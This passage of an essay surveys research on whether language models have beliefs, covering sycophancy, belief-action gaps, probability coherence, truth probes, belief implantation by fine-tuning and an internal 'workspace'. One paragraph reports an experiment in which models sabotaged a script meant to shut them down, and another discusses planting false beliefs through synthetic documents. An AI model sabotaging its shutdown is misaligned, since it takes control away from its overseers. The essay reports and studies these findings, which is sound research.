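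She should also have the user object. An assistant that believes the tower is in Paris shouldn't give up the belief just because a user insists on Rome, but what people say is still some evidence. Suppose the assistant gives Paris a probability of 99.9 per cent and Rome the rest, and that users are 16 times as likely to insist on Rome if the tower really is there. Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, then gives

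odds of Paris against Rome = 999 ÷ 16 ≈ 62 to 1

or about 98.4 per cent. If the assistant drops to 50 per cent, it is giving in to the user, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) proposes to measure this by comparing the probabilities a model gives after new information with those that Bayes's rule derives from its own earlier ones.

A belief should also last. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks something and the user tries to guess it. A model could answer every question without contradicting itself and still change its pick halfway through, because many things fit the answers given so far. To detect this, a tester could replay the game to the same point several times and ask the model each time what it had picked.

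### Believing something and accepting it for a purpose

In 1992 the American philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it for a purpose. He imagined owning a chair and a long ladder and thinking each equally likely to be in working order, so that he would bet on either at the same odds. He would take the chair's good condition for granted when he wanted to sit down, but not the ladder's when he was about to climb it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. He would have the same degree of belief about both but accept only that the chair is sound.

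Bratman holds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one project to the next, while what we accept can depend on what we are doing. A builder planning a budget might accept the highest estimate of her costs, to avoid running out of money, without believing that she will spend that much.

A language model often has to work from a false assumption. If a user asks for a story in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, the assistant may have the hero climb it after lunch near the Colosseum and look down on the Tiber. Everything it writes about the tower may be consistent with that location. Suppose the user then says she is about to book a flight to see the real tower. If the assistant tells her to fly to Paris, it had only accepted the Roman location for the story. If it sends her to Rome, we have some reason to think it believes the tower is there.

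A change in action doesn't always separate the two. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a mushroom is safe may bet a pound on it but refuse to eat it, and the same degree of belief explains both decisions. The tester therefore needs a second measure whose stakes stay fixed, such as Bratman's bet. If the result of that measure stays the same while the action changes, the belief probably hasn't changed.

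*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines what models do when wrong answers carry a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs nine, and declining to answer scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays only if

p − 9(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.9

The models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right. But they kept answering when penalties were high, and lost many points they could have saved by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low. Either their stated confidence didn't affect whether they answered, or the points at stake didn't. The same two explanations would apply to a pupil who answers every question in an exam that deducts marks for mistakes.

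### Fragmented belief

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis suggested that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each internally consistent, and that he relied on different fragments in different situations.

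The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use a similar idea to explain why someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. She has the information for the second task but not the first. Language models seem to have the same trouble when a question reverses the direction in which they learned a fact. We could say that they believe the fact only in some situations.

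Fragmentation could be used to explain away any contradiction, so it is informative only if it predicts which situations bring out which belief. Lewis would presumably have said "north to south" every time someone asked him about the railway. If a model gives contradictory answers to exactly the same question in two new conversations, fragmentation doesn't explain the contradiction, because the situation hasn't changed.

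A model can give different answers without being incoherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes, ambiguity and indifference. In an experiment that illustrates ambiguity, models sabotaged a script that would shut them down, but they mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing their task. In another, which illustrates indifference, models had to choose which nation's citizens to save. Their choices looked like preferences, but GPT-4o chose a neutral option whenever researchers offered one.

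Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer, and sampled 20 answers to each from every model. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and eᴴ is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers that agree give 1, and an even split between two positions gives 2. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

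This is good evidence that these models' answers to such questions come from something stable, although Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions and don't claim that it proves the models coherent. It would be hard to compare the models fairly with people, because people would remember their earlier answers and try to match them, which a model without memory between sessions can't do.

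### One degree of belief behind many responses

Even when a model's answers to one question agree, its other responses may not depend on them. Smolin and Wilder tested for this dependence by predicting some of a model's responses from others. Besides kidney disease, they used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and forecasts of the results of social science experiments. They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each setting.

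They assume that a model has a degree of belief z in each case, such as that a certain player is the werewolf. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each yes-or-no decision then follows the rule

log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b greater than 0

Here a sets how likely the model is to answer "yes" when z is one half (log-odds of 0), and b sets how strongly its choice depends on z. Both a and b are fixed for each type of decision, so only z can vary between decisions of the same type.

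In a harder version, they worked out the rule from two settings and two ways of presenting the decision, then predicted choices in a third setting with a third presentation. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly. A single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses. Both results were much worse for weak models.

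The three presentations described the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above a third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. In each case, acting is the better choice when the probability is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the choice was a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

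The study strengthens the interpretationist case for ascribing degrees of belief to the most capable models as wholes, because the predictions carried over to new settings. It also shows how a model can seem incoherent but still be predictable. A model that consistently bets only when its confidence is higher than the odds require may refuse a bet that its stated probability favours, but an observer who knows this can still predict its choices. People who dislike risk do the same. To compare models with people directly, doctors could answer the sixteen requests about the same patients over several weeks, seeing enough other patients in between to forget their earlier answers.

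### Saying one thing and doing another

In an ordinary knowledge test, the answer a tester marks is also the model's statement of what it believes. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that such a test therefore can't reveal a conflict between belief and action.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition in the same patient, rule it out or defer. The study covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 patients for each. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

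Yamin and colleagues set two conditions for a model's stated probability to be the belief behind its decisions. The first is that the probability should reflect all the relevant information the model has. Suppose a model gives each of forty patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in twenty of them. If the stated figure leaves nothing out, the disease should be equally common in both groups of twenty. If it is more common among the diagnosed patients, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

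All sixteen combinations of model and condition failed this test, but most didn't fail it by much. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. A doctor might fail the same test. She might give two patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but send only one for a scan because something about him worries her. We would still say that she has beliefs about her patients, and that she knows more than she has put into the number.

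The second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. This clearly held in nine of the sixteen combinations and failed in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever. In the other six, the evidence did not rule out that behaviour stayed the same between some levels of stated risk.

A model that passes both tests behaves like a roughly rational agent that believes what it says. Yamin and colleagues note that it could also be a sophisticated agent that is deliberately misreporting. Newer models seem to do better on the first test. Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief from many responses and found that capable models' decisions usually contained little information about the outcome beyond that estimate.

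Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They concluded that the confidence models express when answering ordinary questions doesn't align with how they behave when they interact with users or carry out tasks. One of their tests, as Yamin and colleagues describe it, checks whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* describes similar findings, in which models' actions often contradicted their stated confidence when they placed bets, used tools or faced challenges from users.

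These results needn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues ask whether an action matches a stated confidence, while Smolin and Wilder ask whether an observer can predict the action from what the model says elsewhere. A traveller relying on an AI assistant needs both. If the assistant says it is 90 per cent sure of her flight time but acts as if it were 60 per cent sure, it doesn't help her much that a statistician could have predicted the action from the assistant's other answers.

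*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that a model's stated confidence follows how committed the model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. That would be compatible with belief, because people can be strongly committed to falsehoods, but it would make stated confidence weaker evidence of knowledge.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported when asked separately that a direction was blocked, but still moved that way and hit the wall. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between the estimates models state and the actions they choose.

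Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its written reasoning and made it choose at once. Its final choice was typically stable about halfway through. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier. The model's written reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it had to act immediately.

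People make similar slips. Someone who has moved her kitchen bin may walk to its old place, although she could say where it is if asked. We wouldn't conclude from this that she doesn't know where the bin is, but we might if she did it for months and never used the new place. The grid examples are like the first few slips. To decide whether the model believes that the way is blocked, a tester would need to know how often it acts accordingly when it correctly reports the blockage.

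### Probabilities that contradict each other

If a model has a single set of degrees of belief, the probabilities it states should fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test this with a method from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They treat a stated probability as the price of a bet that pays £1 if the event happens. The probabilities are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book, which is a combination of such bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

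In one example, a model gave a 40 per cent chance that a share price would fall slightly the next day and a 38.33 per cent chance that it would rise slightly. These add up to 78.33 per cent, but the model gave 81.67 per cent to the claim that the price would do one or the other. If each bet pays £1, someone could buy the first two bets for a total of 78.33p and sell the third for 81.67p. If the price moves only slightly, her winnings from one of the first two bets cover what she owes on the third. If it moves a lot, no bet pays out. She keeps 3.34p either way, or about 1.1p for each £1 bet.

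Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about shares on 100 occasions, with each question in a separate session. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most coherent answers. Someone betting against them could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2p for each pound staked, compared with about 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, the study's main model, was less coherent when questions linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

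The models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model certain that every share would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models' probabilities often break basic rules when each question is asked in a separate conversation, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. A model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation and make later ones fit, so coherence across separate conversations is better evidence of a stable degree of belief. Earlier studies cited in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often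 than smaller ones.

People break these rules too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. They still had beliefs about Linda. To compare people fairly with a model, researchers would have to ask them about fourteen related events on different days without letting them see their earlier answers.

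Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions fit their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily state probabilities that were consistent with each other. The fit with decisions matters more for judging whether the system as a whole believes something, because a belief has to guide what a system does but needn't be a precise number.

### Moore's paradox

The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. But a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and here she goes on to deny that she does.

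Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether it made sense for someone called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do in the same kind of test.

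The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. They accepted her remark much more often when a teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she said something. A model's answers should match if it worked out what she meant by thinking about what she would say, but often they didn't. Most models' answers implied that Robin would never make the paradoxical remark if she disbelieved something despite good evidence for it, yet many also named this as a situation in which she might have made it. Written reasoning made this mismatch more common. The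 reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore in over 89 per cent of some tests, so these models may have been applying a rule learned in training.

The study shows that these models can judge many sentences about belief correctly without a unified way of reasoning about speakers. It does not test whether the models believe what they assert. Chatbots sometimes come close to Moore's sentence when they say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and, if asked, that as AI systems they have no beliefs. This would be absurd from a person, but a chatbot's denial might be true, or it might be a phrase that developers trained it to use, so it is weak evidence either way.

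### Implanting a belief and seeing how far it spreads

In all these studies, researchers have to guess what a model believes before they test it. They can avoid this by training a belief into the model and seeing what else changes. Direct edits to a model's weights generalise poorly to related facts, but training on text might generalise better.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models absorb false claims. The tests included whether a claim changed rough estimates that depended on it only through several steps of reasoning, and whether it survived the model's own critical examination or a challenge from someone else. Prompts and direct edits to the model worked poorly. Training on documents that a language model had written as if the claim were true often worked much better, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.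 Someone who read the same false report in dozens of newspapers would probably come to believe it too, and would be quicker to doubt it if it conflicted with much else she knew.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, implanted beliefs about the self in language models. They drew on psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try. They trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned about 343 reactions expressing one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these three. Very few reactions used a word that named the belief.

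The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent. Training on neutral reactions didn't produce this change.

The training also affected behaviour. Three of the models took factual quizzes with and without the option to answer "I don't know". Without it, the versions trained to be "incapable" and "capable" got about the same number of questions right. But on questions that both could answer, the "incapable" versions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. They were also more likely to give up when someone told them that an answer was wrong. This is better evidence than the questionnaire, because the training text didn't mention factual quizzes.

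The results support the claim that a few hundred reactions can change many kinds of output in the same direction. They are weaker evidence that the models believe they are incapable. Even after training, the models chose some other belief's reply on most items, and the trained belief wasn't stronger in the situations where it was most relevant. The researchers also measured each reply's general appeal by replacing the situation with a neutral opening. When they removed that appeal from the results, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the change may therefore have been a general preference for certain replies. The study also didn't test whether evidence that the models were capable would change their answers, as it should if the answers expressed a belief.

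For a human comparison, Wu and colleagues gave a shorter questionnaire to 515 Chinese-speaking adults. How often people chose a belief on one kind of question correlated only weakly (0.21) with how often they chose the same belief on another kind. The correlation with a different belief that was equally positive or negative was 0.14. People who scored above the usual threshold for depression chose negative replies on 36 per cent of items, compared with 19 per cent for everyone else. Since even people above the threshold chose negative replies less than half the time, we shouldn't expect a model with a negative belief about itself to choose them most of the time.

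Graham and colleagues give another reason for caution about narrow training. They tested versions of GPT-4.1 that developers had trained further on one kind of material, and found that most contradicted themselves much more than the original. One model, trained to write insecure computer code, gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, while GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The two least coherent models also scored 16 and 20 points lower on a mathematics test, so the training may have done more general damage. Mixing ordinary material into the training data restored coherence in the models where they tried it.

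Another model was trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" The training seems to have made "Hitler" a likely answer to many questions instead of giving the model a false belief about who it was. The same may be true of the models that learned to sound incapable, because their judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves.

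## What evidence from inside a model adds

When a model's answers don't show whether it believes something or has only learned to produce certain words, researchers can look at its activations. They often do this with a probe, a small classifier like the one used to read the positions of pieces from Othello-GPT.

### How to train a probe for truth

Researchers start with statements they already know to be true or false. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", which is true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", which is false. The researchers run each statement through the model, record the activations at one layer and label them "true" or "false". They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, then test it on new statements. The probe never receives the sentences,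 so it can do well only if the activations carry information that correlates with truth.

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number, the probe calculates

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. It answers "true" if the score is above zero. Training chooses w and b. Since w also picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, researchers say that a model has a truth direction if true statements lie further along some direction than false ones do.

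A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is labelled true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare using one to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. But the labels record what is true, not what the model believes. If a model has picked up the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that correctly detected this belief would disagree with the label. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend starting with settled facts that the model should have learned.

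On settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online, and a probe could be tracking any of these. The model may also not use the information the probe finds. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. It carries information about the city's streets, but that information is no help to someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk.

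### Negated sentences

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would get. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

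Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid using labels. Their method looks for a way of reading the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a coherent believer would. Herrmann and Levinstein also found this method fragile, because too many other properties meet this condition. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they generally reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could also give probabilities that add up to 1.

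Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied with better results. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over from one set of statements to another. But the direction for ordinary statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a single feature for truth.

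Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models have two truth directions. One separates true from false in general, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version of this idea, g is the general direction and p is the one that reverses. The difference between the activations for a true statement and a false one is then

ordinary statements: g + p

negated statements: g − p

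A probe trained only on ordinary statements might use w = g + p. Applied to negated statements, its score for a true one would exceed its score for a false one by

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g and p are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If p is longer, the probe tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence could learn to use g alone, which separates true from false equally well in both if g and p are at right angles. So the early probes may have failed on negated sentences even though the models had a general truth direction.

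More recent work has narrowed the claim but not settled it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a truth direction, but finds that truth probes generalise well and that simple ones are enough where a model clearly has such a direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find that the directions depend heavily on the layer, appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and work better at some levels of difficulty than at others. They also find that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the directions and how well probes generalise.

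The differences between layers needn't be evidence against a single representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for sentences with more complex logical structure. One intuitive explanation, suggested by Herrmann and Levinstein, is that you might judge "A and B" by judging A, then B, then the whole sentence. The effect of instructions is harder to reconcile with belief, because asking someone to check a statement shouldn't normally change what she believes about it. But the instruction may only change how much work the model does on the statement.

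### Intervening on the Othello board

The experiments with Othello-GPT show why an intervention is better evidence than a probe. In Othello, a player has to place a piece so that it traps one or more of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of her own. Suppose a move is legal only because a certain piece belongs to the opponent. Researchers can change the activations so that the probe classifies that piece as the player's own, without changing the list of moves. If the model uses the information that the probe detects, it should stop predicting the move and start predicting any moves that the altered board allows.

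The model's predictions did change in this way. The list of moves still described the old board, so it couldn't have produced the new predictions.

The board studies also show that researchers can look for the wrong concept. Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe to read whether each piece was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe worked if it read whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either description from the other. But a black piece belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a linear probe for black pieces would have to reverse its reading after every move.

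Someone looking for a representation of truth inside a model could make a similar mistake. The model may distinguish between what it should and should not assume in the current conversation. On plain factual statements, that distinction would look very much like one between true and false.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

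- *Accuracy*: on subjects the model should know about, the representation should mostly mark truths as true. If it marks the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome and makes similar mistakes everywhere, it can't explain why the model's answers are good.
- *Coherence*: the representation should fit together logically and survive rewording. If it marks "The tower is in Paris" as true, it should mark "The tower is not in Paris" as false. It should also cover combinations of claims, such as "The tower is in Paris and Proust was French".
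- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers, job candidates and other subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation in producing its output, in the way that a believer relies on a belief.

Marks and Tegmark's truth direction does well on accuracy, at least in large models and for clear factual statements. Its coherence is less certain, because ordinary and negated statements about cities have different directions. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues describe might fix this.

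Philosophers interpret the same results on uniformity differently. Friedman and Duede think the results suggest a representation that meets the criterion, because probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. Herrmann and Levinstein see the differences between directions as weak evidence against uniformity. A probe that worked across many subjects but not all sentence forms would partly justify both interpretations.

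To test whether a model uses their direction, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether a statement was true or false, changed the activations along the direction, and measured how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using the direction to judge truth. But judging truth is only one task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention made the model treat "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the representation also guides advice.

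The truth direction therefore partly meets the criteria. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about its use unclear, and use matters most for deciding whether the system as a whole believes anything. A direction that only helped a model answer "true" or "false" would be almost as isolated as the rat's aversion to a food.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because they thought in 2024 that behavioural evidence about the models was scarce. They note, for example, that a model can't collect its winnings from a bet and that models don't plan for the long term. They don't claim that belief in general requires an internal representation, and their reason for looking inside is weaker now that models work as agents. Smolin and Wilder could also predict capable models' bets from their other responses, even though nobody paid the models.

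### Facts that a model does not state

Internal and behavioural evidence can disagree about what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones using a model's activations, and used its output as one way of scoring answers. By this measure, models had on average 40 per cent more knowledge than their outputs showed. In some cases the probe ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

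It doesn't follow that the system as a whole knows these facts. The probe reads the activations after the model has received both the question and a proposed answer, so the result is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling it. We say that someone who can't recall a street's name but picks it out from a list knew it in some sense, but she picks it out herself, whereas in the experiment the probe does this for the model.

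What the model can do with the same information matters. If it can correctly judge whether a proposed answer is right, it can use the information in at least one task, which is some reason to say that the system knows the fact but can't easily recall it. If it can only guess while the probe gets the answer right, the information is more like what your visual system has about your eye movements. Part of the system carries the information, but the system as a whole can't report it or act on it.

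Even a claim about one part of the model needs further evidence. A probe learns from labelled examples, and it might combine clues that the model never combines, such as how common a name is and whether it belongs to the right kind of company. Researchers could check for this by changing the activations the probe relies on and seeing whether the model's judgement of the answer changes.

A model can give a wrong answer while using the right representation. Yetman points out that someone who always lines up her map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though she is using a good map. Calderon and colleagues' models could state some facts only after working through a question in writing, so those facts were available to the system, but only with some effort.

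### A workspace inside a model

We could decide whether a fact belongs to the whole system by listing the tasks in which the system can use it. Researchers at Anthropic have found something inside their Claude models that might indicate when a fact is available in this way.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from global workspace theory, an account of how people have conscious access to information. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work largely on their own. In the paper's example, some of them adjust your posture and breathing while you read, without your noticing. Information becomes available to you when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read, and you can then talk about it and reason with it.

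Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say at that point or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h

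h is the list of activations at that layer, h_final is the list at the last layer, and the fraction is how much each entry of h_final changes when an entry of h changes slightly. They averaged this over a thousand texts so that J would reflect what activations generally dispose the model to say, rather than their effect in one text. Multiplying J by a particular h and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what those activations dispose the model to say.

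This gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can combine to form. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

They found that models also reason with what is in the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears there, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

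One swap can also affect several tasks. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best when the original concept was already strongly present in the J-space.

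Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
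| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model kept writing Spanish, so information about the language must have been present outside the J-space.

In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines at about the right point, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65" but did not affect where it broke lines when it continued the text.

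This is close to the difference between information that only part of a system has and information the whole system has. While the model is only breaking lines, it uses the line length for that one task. Once someone asks about the length, the model can state the number or use it in a further step, such as giving the first letter of the number's name. It is less clear whether the model knew the number before anyone asked, because being able to find something out isn't the same as already knowing it.

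Gurnee and colleagues also built probe directions for unspoken steps in a model's reasoning, such as the spider, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they also held the relevant J-space activations at their original values, swapping the outside part changed the answer as expected only 6 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore pick up a lot of information that is not in a form the model can reason with.

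These findings come mainly from Anthropic's researchers studying the company's own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory call the result a landmark (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), but they also list differences from the brain. For example, about 25 words can be active in the J-space at once, whereas people can hold only three or four items in working memory. However, many of the 25 words may describe a single idea.

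### Whether the workspace marks beliefs

Information in the J-space is available for certain uses, but the model does not always use it. "Spanish" was there while the model continued the passage, yet replacing it did not change the continuation. A belief also need not be in the J-space at a given moment, since someone can believe that oranges are not green without thinking about oranges. If the J-space marks a system's beliefs, it must do so through what enters it when a task requires a fact, not through what it contains at a given moment.

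A concept can also be available without the model believing anything about it. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" was at the top of the list at several layers, but the model had no reason to believe that the painting showed an orange. A concept was also more likely to appear when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned.

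The hardest problem is that a belief is about a proposition, while the lens finds single words. The researchers acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. If the list contained "tower", "Paris" and "Rome", the model might be placing the tower in Paris, placing it in Rome or comparing the two cities. A swap can help to distinguish these cases, because replacing "Paris" should change the model's answer about the tower only if the model was using "Paris" to answer. The lens therefore helps to show what is available to the system, but researchers need other evidence to show what it takes to be true.

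### Reading propositions from a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes a research programme that would supply what the lens leaves out by interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as the belief that the tower is in Paris or the goal of booking a hotel near it. A central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. If an assistant booked the wrong ticket, an engineer could check the log to see whether it had a false belief about where the tower was or the wrong goal.

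Existing tools for looking inside a model can only partly show what it believes. A truth probe classifies statements that a researcher has chosen, so it can't produce a list of the model's beliefs. The Jacobian lens doesn't need a list of statements, but it records words rather than whole statements. Neither tool alone can distinguish believing something from wanting it to be true.

Friedman and Duede object to a common way of pursuing such a programme. Researchers find a candidate representation, check it against a list of features that belief is supposed to have, and call it a belief if it has them. Friedman and Duede think the list is too easy to satisfy, because what a model merely accepts for a purpose, in Bratman's sense, can also affect its output, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent. They think a tester has to watch a system in different situations to tell acceptance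 from belief or to recognise fragmented beliefs.

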